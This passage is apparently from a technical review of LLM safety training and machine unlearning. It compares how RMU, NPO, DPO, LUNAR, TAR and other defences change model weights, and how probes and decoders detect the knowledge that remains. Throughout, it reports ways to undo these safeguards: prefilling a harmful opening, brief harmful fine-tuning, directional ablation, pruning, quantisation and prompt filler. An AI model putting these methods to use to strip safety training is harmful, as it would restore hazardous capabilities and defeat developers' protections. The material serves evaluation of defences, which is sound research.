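where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that the chat model and the base model give to token $i$. Suppose the chat model opens with a refusal 96% of the time and the base model does so 10% of the time. Treating that as a choice between two options, $D$ is about 2.05. If the two models agree on the fiftieth token, $D$ is zero there. In both the Llama and Gemma models, the divergence was far higher at the first few tokens than later.

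The researchers then gave the base models, which had no safety training, the opening words of a refusal. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. Ordinary text seldom follows "I apologize, but I cannot" with full instructions, so a model needs to learn little more than how to begin a refusal. But when given the start of a harmful answer, the chat models continued with harmful text more than half the time. Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changed the first tokens most, and raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps.

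Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data. People don't write examples in which an assistant begins a harmful answer and then refuses, so the model isn't trained to stop partway through. Newer training methods seem able to change this. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of DPO suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as the standard form, and that the advantage held well into the response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's activations still distinguish harmful from harmless text while it writes a harmful answer. The researchers interrupted harmful answers with the markers that normally open an assistant's turn, and found that the activations at those markers separated the two more clearly the further the answer had gone.

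### Small edits around intact abilities

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) examined the mechanism in more detail in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*. They built an artificial language in which each request combined a task with an object. Neither part was unsafe by itself. The combination determined whether the request was safe, as with "design a bicycle" and "design a bomb". They trained small transformers on this language in three ways: by imitating refusals, by DPO, and by a form of unlearning that lowers the error on the safe response and raises it on the unsafe one. Where they could, they checked the results on Llama models.

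All three methods made small changes to the MLP weights, and the changes moved unsafe inputs into the null space of those weights, which is the set of inputs that a matrix turns into zero. Suppose a matrix passes its input through unchanged, with safe requests lying along the first axis and unsafe ones along the second. Then add

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

After the weight change, the safe input $(3, 0)$ still produces $(3, 0)$, but the unsafe input $(0, 4)$ produces $(0, 0)$. The rest of the network keeps its earlier abilities but no longer receives the unsafe input's signal. Jailbreaks worked because they produced activations that resembled those of safe requests, so the change did not affect them.

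This study used unlearning as another way to teach refusal, not to remove facts. Its result shows that a loss called "unlearning" need not produce a different kind of change.

### RMU, NPO and DPO on the same model

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* contains the one direct comparison for hazardous knowledge. It compares the released RMU version of Zephyr-7B with two versions trained for the paper. One was trained with NPO, which treats the forget set as answers to avoid. The other was trained with DPO to prefer a refusal to the correct answer, as in ordinary safety training, but only on the topics that RMU targets. Accuracy was measured on the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, taking the most probable letter as the model's answer even if the model would have refused in conversation. The original model scored 64.4%. The figures in brackets in the table are the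 share of the lost accuracy that came back.

| Measurement | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defended model | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8% (6%) | 38.6% (26%) | 48.2% (56%) |
| Directional ablation | 64.7% (101%) | 45.1% (45%) | 50.7% (62%) |
| Pruning | 54.0% (70%) | 40.4% (31%) | 50.4% (62%) |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples | 62.4% (94%) | 47.4% (51%) | 57.3% (81%) |

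Of the three methods, RMU makes the answers hardest to read with the logit lens, but it is also the easiest to undo. Both results are consistent with RMU adding a large random vector at an early layer, which obscures the answers at every later layer until someone removes it. DPO leaves the answers much easier to read at intermediate layers but is somewhat harder to reverse.

Earlier researchers removed the same direction at every layer of the RMU model, but accuracy recovered to only about 54%, and they attributed the remaining loss to a deeper mechanism. In this experiment, the researchers estimated a separate direction for each layer, and accuracy returned fully to 64.7%. Whatever the deeper mechanism is, it doesn't seem to have destroyed much knowledge of biology. The 32 vectors contain more than enough numbers to encode the answers to 1,273 questions, but the researchers averaged them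 over many prompts and didn't fit them to the test answers.

NPO resisted every intervention better than DPO did, and better than RMU on everything except the logit lens. The researchers see this as a sign of deeper unlearning, but it could also be a sign of damage. The NPO model scored 52.1% on MMLU, compared with 57.1% for RMU and 58.1% for the original, and ablation lowered its score further, to 45.6%. If NPO has made the model worse at answering questions in general, an intervention that removes the obstacle won't fully restore the score. However, DPO lowered the MMLU score even more, to 49.7%, and the DPO model still recovered better than the NPO model, so general damage can't easily explain the whole difference.

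The researchers conclude that current unlearning is not fundamentally different from safety training. This is a fair description of the outcome, since the knowledge largely survived in the RMU and DPO models and partly in the NPO model. The mechanisms are less alike than the conclusion suggests. RMU disturbs an early layer, and its effect on biology can be removed completely, whereas a single direction per layer accounts for less than two thirds of DPO's effect.

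### Sparsity: how many weights carry the defence?

In the pruning test, the same group used Wei and colleagues' method to find the smallest set of weights responsible for each model's loss of biology accuracy. The set was 0.9% of the weights for RMU, 2.0% for NPO and 2.4% for DPO. Zeroing these weights raised biology accuracy by at least 10 points in every model. By this measure, RMU's effect is concentrated in fewer weights than that of DPO, which trains the model to refuse.

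The percentages aren't strictly comparable because they correspond to very different recoveries, 70% of the loss for RMU and 31% for NPO. RMU's figure also partly reflects its design, which allowed it to change only about 2.4% of the weights.

A participant in an AI safety course measured sparsity in another way, by subtracting the original weights from the defended ones. The defences were gradient difference, RMU and SimNPO (a simplified variant of NPO), each applied to a Llama 3.1 8B model already trained on the invented biographies in the TOFU benchmark. This version of RMU changed weights throughout the network, in both the attention parts and the MLP blocks. On average, SimNPO changed weights two to four times as much as the other two defences did.

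The participant then compressed the models in two standard ways. Four-bit quantisation rounds every weight to one of 16 levels, and magnitude pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer, which was 0.992 in the original model and 0.104 in a model never trained on the biographies.

| Defence | Defended model | 4-bit rounding | 20% pruned | 30% pruned |
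|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.028 | 0.672 | 0.979 | 0.938 |
| RMU | 0.067 | 0.649 | 0.963 | 0.940 |
| SimNPO | 0.088 | 0.210 | 0.333 | 0.935 |

Neither kind of compression uses the forget set, so compression can't have taught the model anything about these authors. Rounding works because the changes are so small. If the levels are 0.01 apart, an original weight of 0.0312 and a defended weight of 0.0309 both become 0.03, which erases the defence's change to that weight. SimNPO's larger changes survive rounding better. Pruning works because the defences had made many of their largest changes to weights close to zero, which pruning removes. With gradient difference, 76% of the most-changed weights in the MLP output matrices were among the smallest tenth by size.

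All three defences changed weights across the whole model, but they lost nearly all their effect after an operation that only deletes weights. The widespread changes had therefore not removed the facts from these models. This evidence comes from a single project on facts learned by fine-tuning, and unlearning older knowledge might leave a different pattern.

### Rank: how many directions does the change have?

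A weight change can alter every entry of a matrix and still have rank 1, because multiplying one column by one row can fill the whole matrix. Rank and sparsity therefore need separate measurements.

LUNAR is the clearest case of a low-rank defence. It retrains a single matrix, the output matrix of one MLP block, so that questions about the forget set produce the activations that normally lead to "I don't know". Another participant in the same course applied it to Llama-2-7B with a benchmark of invented legal contracts and found that the weight change had a rank of nearly 1. Ablating the top direction raised the defended model's accuracy from about 5% to 100%. The participant could also estimate this direction without the original model, by comparing activations on questions the model refused with activations on questions it answered. The estimate was almost parallel to the true direction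 (a cosine of 0.988), but ablating it recovered only 45%.

Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model when it happened to answer correctly, raised accuracy from 5% to 60% in a different way. It mostly changed layers before the LUNAR matrix and left the matrix itself unchanged. Wei and colleagues had inferred the same kind of workaround from their freezing experiment.

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) extended this approach to defences not designed around a single matrix. They found the 20 strongest output directions of the weight change in each attention and MLP output matrix, a step that requires no text, and removed activations along those directions when they looked unusual. On the RMU model, this recovered about 77% of the original biology performance and 39% of the cybersecurity performance. On the Llama-3 model defended with representation rerouting, combining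 this method with a short addition to the prompt raised compliance with harmful requests from 9.6% to 82.1%.

Zou and colleagues' tests left open whether rerouting adds removable directions of its own. The second result suggests that it does, although the prompt may account for part of the result.

A third model resisted the intervention most. Its developers had fine-tuned it on altered text to make it forget Harry Potter, and Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that this edited the knowledge more deeply. However, the model's resistance doesn't show that it forgot the material, and *Behemoth* (Iofinova and Alistarh, 2026) cites an audit that found much of the Harry Potter knowledge still in it.

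*Behemoth* measures how the rank of the weight change varies with the size of the task. Iofinova and Alistarh trained a transformer with 31 million parameters entirely on artificial facts, so they knew everything it had learned. When they fine-tuned all its weights to alter one fact, fewer than 40 of a possible 256 directions captured 95% of the weight change, and the effective rank was especially low in the MLP blocks. The effective rank was much higher when they altered ten facts or made the model forget one attribute of every subject. Training fewer layers reduced it again, in some cases by a factor of ten, so effective rank depends on the training set-up as well as the task.

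Their most useful experiment on removal involved two attributes that always had the same value. To make the model forget the first, they trained it to give the same answer for everyone, then asked it about the second. With low-rank fine-tuning, the model often lost the second attribute too. With full-rank fine-tuning, it forgot the first thoroughly but kept the second almost intact, so anyone who could read the second could still infer the first. This shows that a higher-rank change can leave more of the information in the model than a lower-rank one, but it doesn't prove that the original record of the first attribute survived, because the model may have stored the two separately.

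Effective rank also ignores what directions do and counts them only by size. Suppose a weight change has one singular value of 5 and a hundred of 1. The squares add up to 125, and capturing 95% of that takes 95 directions, so the change counts as widely spread. But if only the first direction responds to hazardous text, ablating it undoes the defence.

### Layers: stored facts or the way to them?

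Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, asked which part of the network unlearning changes. They treat each MLP block as a memory, with coefficients $m$ for how strongly the neurons fire and a matrix $W_V$ of value vectors for what they write to the stream. The block's output is

$$M = m\,W_V.$$

On this view, facts are stored in the value vectors, and the coefficients determine which ones the model retrieves. The researchers made Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B unlearn ten well-known concepts each, using DPO or gradient difference on text from the models' original training data. They then restored one component at a time to its original state, five layers at once, and measured how far the logits returned to those of the original model. A score of 0 means no recovery, and 1 means full recovery.

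Restoring the value vectors scored below 0.001 at every layer. Restoring the coefficients in the last two or three layers scored 0.8 or more, and restoring both coefficients and attention scored above 0.9. Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning had changed how the models retrieve knowledge without changing the stored knowledge.

The first result is weaker evidence than it looks, because restoring a fact alone would achieve nothing if the defence had both erased it and blocked the route to it. The second result is more informative. It shows that the defended model's value vectors can still turn the right coefficients into words. But those coefficients came from the original model as it answered the same question. The original model has largely computed its answer by the time it reaches the last layers, so the restored coefficients may already contain that answer. The experiment therefore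 can't establish that the defended model's earlier layers still hold the fact.

*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) avoids that problem by changing only the prompt. Across six unlearning methods and three models, emphasising the keywords that the models had stopped attending to brought back much of the knowledge. This also suggests that unlearning had impaired the models' retrieval of that knowledge.

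RMU doesn't fit neatly into the division between storage and retrieval. The released version trains only value vectors and leaves the coefficient weights alone, the opposite of what Hong and colleagues found for DPO. But changing value vectors doesn't necessarily erase facts. RMU's effect on biology knowledge is the easiest to reverse, because the new value vectors mostly add noise.

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, offer a way to compare methods layer by layer. They run the original model on a question, replace its residual stream at one layer with the defended model's, and measure how far the log-probability of the right answer falls. They divide this by the fall they get when the replacement comes from a model that never saw the facts. If the log-probability falls by 0.5 with the defended model's activations and by 2.0 with the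 other model's, the layer scores 0.25. The average score over the layers that matter runs from 0 (the knowledge is intact) to 1 (as if the model had never learned it).

In a test of eight methods on TOFU with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, RMU scored 0.667, NPO 0.619, and DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer 0.686. Simply training the model to imitate "I don't know" scored 0.251. Again, unlearning showed no clear advantage over the kind of preference training developers use for refusals. All four scores were below 0.77, the level that best separated models that had seen the facts from models that hadn't. A variant that trains the model to prefer plausible alternative answers reached 0.816.

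RMU's score probably overstates erasure. If its activations contain a large random vector, pasting them into the original model obscures the answer there too, and the test counts this as erasure even though ablation could restore the answer. The logit lens can also overstate erasure. Lee and colleagues found that the lens gave an erasure score of 0.801 for one question put to a DPO model, while their own test gave 0.209. The defence had shifted the activations into a form that the original model's remaining layers could decode but the output layer couldn't.

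### Does a spread-out change mean removal?

A low-rank weight change is good evidence that knowledge was not removed. Suppose a matrix stores a thousand unrelated facts, each producing a different output vector. A rank-1 change can only add multiples of one fixed vector to the output, so it can't cancel a thousand different ones. If the model stops answering all thousand questions, the change must be blocking the answers rather than deleting the facts. The near-rank-1 edit in LUNAR is an example and, as expected, was completely reversed.

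High rank is much weaker evidence that knowledge was removed. Deleting a thousand separately stored facts takes a high-rank change, but so does blocking access to each fact separately. The first stage of TAR comes close to this separate blocking, since it gives every token its own random vector. By itself, that stage was almost as easy to reverse as RMU, so spreading the disturbance over thousands of directions added very little resistance.

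RepNoise makes a model resist fine-tuning only if it can change the early layers, but the measurements in the RepNoise paper don't show that it removes information from those layers.

Spreading a change out can still make it harder to undo. SimNPO's larger changes withstood rounding that reversed unlearning by gradient difference, and Xiao and colleagues got much better resistance by steering unlearning away from the directions in which activations vary most. But pruning a further tenth of the weights brought the answers back in SimNPO's case, so its larger changes had only made recovery harder.

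None of these comparisons of rank and sparsity included the full versions of TAR or RepNoise, the two defences built specifically to withstand fine-tuning. If TAR's weight change had a very low rank, that would be strong evidence against the idea that TAR removes knowledge, but a high rank wouldn't settle the question.

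## Can probes still read the removed knowledge?

Li and colleagues' linear probes did little better than guessing on RMU models, yet ablation later restored all of Zephyr-7B's lost accuracy in biology. A probe can therefore miss knowledge that a model still has. It can also learn the knowledge from its own training data, which makes the model seem to have it.

### How researchers build a knowledge probe

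*LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces facts from a model's training data to its answers, describes a typical probing procedure. The researchers write each question twice, once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. They run both versions through the model and record each layer's activations at the last token. For each layer, they fit a probe, a logistic regression that turns a weighted sum of the activations into an estimated probability that the answer is correct. They choose the layer whose probe does best on one set of questions and report that probe's results on another.

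Choosing the best layer on different questions from those used to score it keeps chance from inflating the result. Li and colleagues tested their four-choice probes on about 636 questions, half of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. A probe that guessed every time would score 25% on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. Zephyr-7B has 32 layers, and the highest score among 32 independent guessing probes would typically be 28% or 29%. A best-layer score slightly above 25% is therefore not evidence that knowledge remains.

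In *LUMOS*, the wrong answers come from the model's own output where possible, so a probe might succeed partly by recognising the model's phrasing. The four-choice format avoids this because every prompt contains all four options, but the right option may still stand out, for example by being longer.

### When the probe supplies the answer

A four-way linear probe on Zephyr-7B's activations has 16,384 weights, enough to fit any set of answers to 636 training questions, including random ones.

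Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe learns by itself. They studied probes that read grammatical properties, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. In a control task, each word gets an arbitrary label instead, which only the probe can learn. They define

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on arbitrary labels}.$$

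A probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 60% on the arbitrary ones has a selectivity of 35 points. If it scored 90% on the arbitrary ones, its selectivity would be 5 points, and its success on the real labels could come mostly from memorisation. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes predicted parts of speech about as accurately as small neural networks and were more selective.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this standard favours probes that are bad at memorising, and that simple probes are more likely to understate what a model has learned. The objection matters in safety work, where the serious mistake is to declare hazardous knowledge gone when it isn't. But a powerful probe trained on hazardous answers may memorise them itself. Control tasks don't cleanly separate the probe's contribution from the model's either. *Probing via Prompting*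 (2022) found that accuracy on arbitrary labels dropped substantially when the activations came from a randomly initialised model, although in theory this accuracy should depend only on the probe.

Hewitt and Liang's control works because the same words recur in the training and test data. WMDP questions don't recur, so any probe trained on arbitrary answers would score about 25% on the held-out half, and selectivity would just be accuracy minus 25 points. A useful control must preserve any shortcut the probe might be taking. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict success from activations at different points in a chain of reasoning. The researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same point, so a control probe could exploit only the position, and the real probes still did better. For WMDP,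 a comparable control might use only the length and style of the options.

Another solution is to train the probe without the removed material. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) uses artificial sequences generated by known rules, and its fine-tuning data omits some of those rules. The researchers train the probe on sequences that follow the kept rules and test it on sequences that follow the omitted ones. If the probe succeeds, it can't have learned the omitted rules from its own training. But it will also fail if the model still represents those rules in a different form, so a failure doesn't show that the model has lost them.

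### What should a model without the knowledge score?

Random guessing is often the wrong baseline for a probe's accuracy, as Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) found with image classifiers in *Erased, but Not Gone*. They trained a network to sort pictures into ten classes, then used several unlearning methods to remove one class. They also trained networks from scratch without that class. To probe each network, they replaced its final layer with a new linear layer and trained only that layer on labelled pictures of all ten classes.

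| Network | Output accuracy on removed class | Probe accuracy on removed class |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% |
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 45.1% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% |
| SSD | 0% | 70.2% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 74.7% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 83.4% |

Guessing would score 10%, but the probe reached 45.1% on a network retrained from scratch without the class. If the missing class is aeroplanes, the features the network uses to tell birds from ships and trucks also help pick out aeroplanes, and the probe learns the rest from its labelled examples. A probe score above 10% therefore doesn't show that a network has kept knowledge of the class. If the retrained network's probe score is set to 0% and the original network's to 100%, SCRUB is at about 2% and POUR-P at 72%, although both score zero on their outputs.

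A network that matches the baseline on the probe can still differ from a retrained network. Yong and colleagues compared how different networks arrange the pictures of the removed class relative to one another, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. Retrained networks averaged 0.800 with one another. SCRUB scored 0.517 against them, lower than the original network's 0.580, so it had moved away from the retrained networks on this measure even though it matched them on the probe. The difference could come from damage to the network rather than retained knowledge of the class.

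The 45.1% figure doesn't carry over to language models. Knowing about ships helps a model recognise aeroplanes, but knowing when Pac-Man was released doesn't help it work out when the WHO was founded. A four-choice probe on a model that had never learned any virology should score closer to chance. General biology and the wording of the options could raise that score, but the size of the increase is unknown without such a model to test.

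### Altered prompts

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested eight defences by altering WMDP biology questions. They translated the questions, rewrote them as poems or conversations, removed technical terms, or put unrelated text in front of them. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, with the best score from ten kinds of alteration. The last column uses tinyMMLU, a 100-question version of MMLU.

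| Defence | WMDP biology, original wording | Best altered prompt | General ability (tinyMMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 32.5% | 54.7% | 58.1% |
| PB&J | 32.3% | 35.2% | 61.2% |
| Representation rerouting | 32.4% | 32.7% | 58.5% |
| RMU | 27.3% | 29.9% | 53.3% |
| RMU with adversarial training | 30.0% | 31.7% | 50.1% |
| TAR | 27.1% | 31.0% | 49.6% |
| Gradient difference | 27.4% | 28.8% | 45.6% |
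| RepNoise | 25.3% | 26.8% | 37.2% |

Altering the prompt recovered the removed knowledge only with ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), another unlearning method. The most effective alteration was a passage of filler unrelated to biology, so the answers must have come from the model. The same kind of filler worked on ELM versions of three other models, including Mistral-7B, whose accuracy rose from 28.9% to 47.2%.

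TAR and RepNoise resisted all ten alterations, but their general ability was low. If we discount lucky guesses, RepNoise's 37.2% on tinyMMLU means the model could answer only about 16% of ordinary exam questions. A model that weak would do badly on virology questions however they were asked, so Jang and colleagues suggest that the resistance may partly reflect a general loss of ability. With only 100 questions, small differences in the last column mean little, but the gap between RepNoise and most of the others is too large to dismiss.

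The reported probe results cover only RMU and ELM, both applied to Zephyr-7B. The original model answered 66.5% of the biology questions correctly, and each defence lowered that to about 30%. Probes on the RMU model found nothing meaningful at any layer, with or without the filler. With ELM, the filler raised the accuracy of both the probes and the model's own answers. The model's accuracy reached 57.3%, recovering about three quarters of what it had lost. The filler did not change the weights, so a probe's failure on the plain questions would not have shown that the ELM model lacked the knowledge.

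In tests by Jang and colleagues, RMU withstood altered prompts better than ELM. They conclude that RMU removes knowledge more robustly, but the ablation results rule out removal as the reason. Their figures also suggest that RMU disturbs the model unevenly. Only 37% of the RMU model's replies were one of the four letters, and 39% of those were right. When the model wrote something else, its highest-scoring letter was right 25% of the time, which is chance. RMU may disturb the model less on some questions, perhaps because they contain fewer of the words that trigger the disturbance, and leave it able to use some of its knowledge on those.

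### Training a decoder to write the answers

Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that a defence can make a linear probe fail to name the right one of four answer letters just by disturbing how the model ranks those four tokens at one position, even while the activations still contain enough information to write out the answer. They therefore replaced the linear probe with a decoder that generates text. For each layer, they took a copy of the defended model's output layer and trained it to produce correct answers from that layer's activations. They trained on 80% of the questions about the forget set and tested on the other 20%.

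They ran this test on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Model | Defences tested |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU (fictitious authors) | Llama 3.2 1B | RMU, NPO, SimNPO |
| MUSE-News (news articles) | Llama 2 7B | NPO, SimNPO, gradient difference and two others |
| WMDP biology, as open questions | Zephyr-7B | RMU, NPO, SimNPO, gradient difference |

On all three, for nearly every defence, the decoders recovered more than the models' outputs revealed. For one MUSE-News question whose answer is 2005, the NPO model answered 2004, but the decoder at layer 28 wrote 2005. On WMDP, another language model graded the written answers from 1 to 4. Gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO leaked almost nothing through their outputs, but the decoders still recovered substantial content. RMU looked strongest on the multiple-choice version, at 31.2% compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO, but did substantially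 worse when a decoder wrote the answers.

These results conflict with the near-chance linear probes, but the decoders are also far more capable of learning answers. For Zephyr-7B, with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, each decoder has

$$32{,}000 \times 4{,}096 \approx 131 \text{ million}$$

weights, about 8,000 times as many as a four-way linear probe. TOFU has 20 questions about each author, so a random split would put about 16 of them in the training set, where they might help with the other four. Feng and colleagues had already found that training on some TOFU questions improved a model's accuracy on others whose answers it couldn't have known. On WMDP, a decoder trained on about a thousand biology answers would learn how such answers usually sound, which might earn partial credit from the grader.

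Reisizadeh and colleagues don't describe training a decoder on a model that had never seen the material, so it isn't clear how much of the recovery was new learning. For RMU, the choice of layer also matters. RMU changes Zephyr-7B only from layer 5 onward, so earlier activations are identical to the original model's, and a decoder trained on them would do equally well on either model. Only a decoder at a later layer can test whether RMU removed anything from the activations.

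They also used the decoders to build a defence, PARS, which adds a term to NPO that penalises whatever the decoders can recover. This made the knowledge harder to restore on MUSE-News but not on TOFU. On TOFU, the share of answers that agreed with the truth was 13.0% for PARS and 18.6% for NPO, but both reached 20.4% after a short period of retraining on forget-set examples. On MUSE-News, PARS still scored lower than NPO after retraining, with 26.8 against 41.5 on verbatim recall and 45.3 against 50.1 on questions (lower is better).

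### Signs of familiarity

Some detectors look for traces of knowledge without trying to recover its content. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, write each question in two versions, one that names the concept ($q_i$) and one that replaces the name ($a_i$), and subtract the activations:

$$\Delta v_i = h(q_i) - h(a_i).$$

The subtraction cancels most of what the two versions share, such as grammar. They reason that mentioning a concept the model knows should shift the activations in a consistent direction across many questions, while the differences for a concept it doesn't know should scatter. One of their measures groups the questions into batches, finds the average direction of each batch, and takes the mean squared distance between those directions. The distance is 0 if the directions are identical and 2 if they are at right angles.

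Across ten models, questions about Harry Potter gave much less scatter than questions about TOFU's invented authors, by an average of 1.2 on this scale. The choice of topics might explain part of the gap. Questions about Harry Potter share one fictional world and repeat a few names. If the TOFU questions named a wider range of people, replacing those names would shift the activations in more varied directions, even in a model that knew them all. Peleg and colleagues got similar results with Star Wars, but they used the same TOFU questions for comparison. A fairer test would compare a famous author with an invented one, using the same number of names.

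They then applied five unlearning methods, including RMU, to three models. In one case, gradient ascent reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones to zero but left the scatter almost unchanged. This suggests that the model still represented the concept as familiar, but not that it could still produce any particular fact about the concept.

RMU could mislead this kind of detector. Suppose two differences have length 10 and lie at right angles, as they might in a model that knows nothing. If naming the concept also triggers an added vector of length 50 in a third direction, the cosine between the differences becomes

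$$\frac{50^2}{50^2 + 10^2} \approx 0.96.$$

The detector would find a tight cluster and report knowledge, although the cluster came from the defence.

The scatter also had no consistent relationship with how easily testers recovered the knowledge. In 44 or 45 runs, Peleg and colleagues found that more scatter correlated with less recovery when testers placed examples in the prompt (−0.51). A related measure of scatter correlated with more recovery when testers steered the activations (+0.48). An auditor therefore can't use a single measurement of scatter to judge whether a defence has made knowledge harder to recover in general.

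Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, study passages that a model can recite, such as the opening of a software licence. A probe can easily separate one memorised passage from a paraphrase by the wording alone, so they train the probe on several memorised passages and their paraphrases, then test it on a pair it hasn't seen. As a control, they repeat the test with two different paraphrases, neither of them memorised. In Mistral-7B, the control probe reached about 80% accuracy at some layers, so most of what could be mistaken for memorisation was an ordinary difference in wording. The real probe was about 30 percentage points more accurate than the control, on average across the layers.

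Even this gain has to be compared with a baseline. It was 32 points in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, but 19 points in a copy with random weights, which had learned nothing. The difference was clearer layer by layer. The random network's gain was largest in the first layer and vanished by the last, while the trained model's gain peaked at 64 points in the fourth.

In Pythia-70M, the probe's accuracy at the last layer was 92.9% before unlearning and stayed there after gradient ascent, NPO and training to say "I don't know". After RMU it fell to 85.7%. With so few passages, the drop may be a single extra mistake, since 13 and 12 correct out of 14 would give these percentages. The RMU run is also a poor test because it barely reduced the model's ability to recite the passages.

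In a more informative experiment, Rupa and Andy trained a small artificial model to imitate a teacher that had never seen the memorised text, until the model almost never produced that text. The probe still scored 92.2% on the model, compared with 66.1% at the teacher's best layer. As with the retrained image classifier, the teacher's score is the right baseline, and it is again well above chance, which is 50% for this probe.

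But the model doesn't rely on the signal the probe reads to recite the passages. When Rupa and Andy ablated the probe's direction in Pythia-70M, the signal at that layer fell by three quarters, yet the model still recited the passages almost as well as before. As with RepNoise's harmfulness probe, the probe detects the model's ability to recognise a kind of text, which is separate from its ability to produce it.

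They also found that a probe can separate two classes perfectly and still score 0%. They trained a model to make memorised and ordinary passages look alike along the direction the first probe used. A new probe then labelled every held-out passage wrongly. An auditor who saw only the score might conclude that the passages had been erased, but reversing each label would give 100%. They therefore recommend, for two-class tests, reporting accuracy or one minus accuracy, whichever is larger, and comparing it with the same statistic on shuffled labels.

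### Why a failed probe is weak evidence about the weights

Linear probes fail on RMU models, which is surprising at first because adding a constant vector shouldn't affect a linear probe. Suppose the first entry of the residual stream is 10 when the right option is A and −10 when it is B. If RMU adds 100 along a second axis, the vectors become $(10, 100)$ and $(-10, 100)$, and a probe that reads only the first entry separates them as easily as before. If RMU had only added a vector to activations that still contained the answer, the probes should have found it.

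A more likely explanation is that the defended model never computes the answer. RMU disturbs Zephyr-7B at layer 7 of 32, where the residual stream contains information about the question but probably not yet about which option is right. Later layers would normally compute the answer, but after rescaling, their input is mostly the added vector, so they compute something else. Probes would then fail at early layers because the answer isn't there yet, and at later layers because it was never computed.

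The three-weight network with the blocked lookup is the extreme case. Its weights still hold both facts, but no probe could recover the answers from its activations, however powerful it was or however much data it had, because the network doesn't compute them. A better probe helps only when the activations contain information that a simpler probe missed.

A failed probe is more informative if the model otherwise processes the text normally. Suppose probes of its activations on a virology question can still identify the virus, the type of question and the meaning of each option, but not the right answer. The model would have had what it needed to look up the answer, so losing the stored fact would be a more plausible explanation, although blocking access to that fact alone would give the same probe results. Li and colleagues' probes tested only for the right answer. RMU, RepNoise and the first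 stage of TAR all push activations on harmful text towards noise or a fixed target. The more they succeed, the less any probe can read from those activations, whether or not the weights still hold the knowledge.

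## Does fine-tuning a defended model bring the original model back?

When a little fine-tuning restores a defended model's lost answers, a test score can't establish that the original model is back, because behaviour, activations and weights can return separately. Behaviour returns when the model answers as the original did, activations return when it processes the question as the original did, and weights return when training reverses the changes that the defence made. A full return of the weights brings back the other two, but a model can regain its behaviour without its old weights.

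A developer who wants a stronger defence needs to know whether fine-tuning reverses the defence's weight change or bypasses it. A larger change might take longer to reverse, but it may not help if fine-tuning bypasses it.

### Measures of return

Treat all of a model's weights as one long vector, and call it $\theta_O$ for the original model, $\theta_D$ for the defended model and $\theta_A$ for the model after someone has attacked it by fine-tuning. The simplest measure is the distance to the original after the attack, $\lVert\theta_A - \theta_O\rVert$, compared with the distance before it, $\lVert\theta_D - \theta_O\rVert$. Another is the angle between the attack's weight change and the way back:

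$$\cos\phi = \frac{(\theta_A - \theta_D)\cdot(\theta_O - \theta_D)}{\lVert\theta_A - \theta_D\rVert\,\lVert\theta_O - \theta_D\rVert}.$$

Suppose a model has two weights. The original is at $(0, 0)$, the defence moves it to $(3, 4)$, and an attack moves it to $(3, 0.5)$. The attack's change is $(0, -3.5)$ and the change that would restore the original is $(-3, -4)$, so the cosine between them is $14/(3.5 \times 5) = 0.8$. The attack points largely towards the original, yet the distance to it falls only from 5 to about 3.0. If the model gives the answer the defence removed whenever its second weight is below 1, the attack fully restores that behaviour without changing the first weight.

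Going further in the same direction would hardly help, because an attack with a cosine of 0.8 can get no closer than $5\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 3$. Even a cosine of 0.1 would be strong evidence that an attack was undoing the defence, since two unrelated directions in a model with billions of weights have a cosine very close to zero. Yet such an attack could reduce the distance by at most 0.5%.

Fine-tuning can restore a model's original behaviour without restoring its original weights. In at least one case, reinforcement learning restored many of a LUNAR model's answers but didn't change the one matrix that the defence had modified. Low-rank fine-tuning often can't fully restore the weights, because the defence changed more directions than the fine-tuning's rank allows it to reverse.

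A third measure follows the straight line between two models,

$$\theta(t) = (1 - t)\,\theta_1 + t\,\theta_2,$$

and records the loss at points along it. If the loss rises well above its values at the two ends, a barrier lies between the models. *A Mechanistic Lens on Mode Connectivity* argues that two models without a barrier between them work in similar ways, and that simple fine-tuning usually produces a model with no barrier between it and its starting point. A barrier is weaker evidence that two models differ. Take a network that multiplies its input by $w^2$, where the right answer is to multiply by 1. Both $w = 1$ and $w = -1$ are perfect, but the midpoint, $w = 0$, always outputs zero. These two networks lie on opposite sides of a barrier and compute exactly the same thing.

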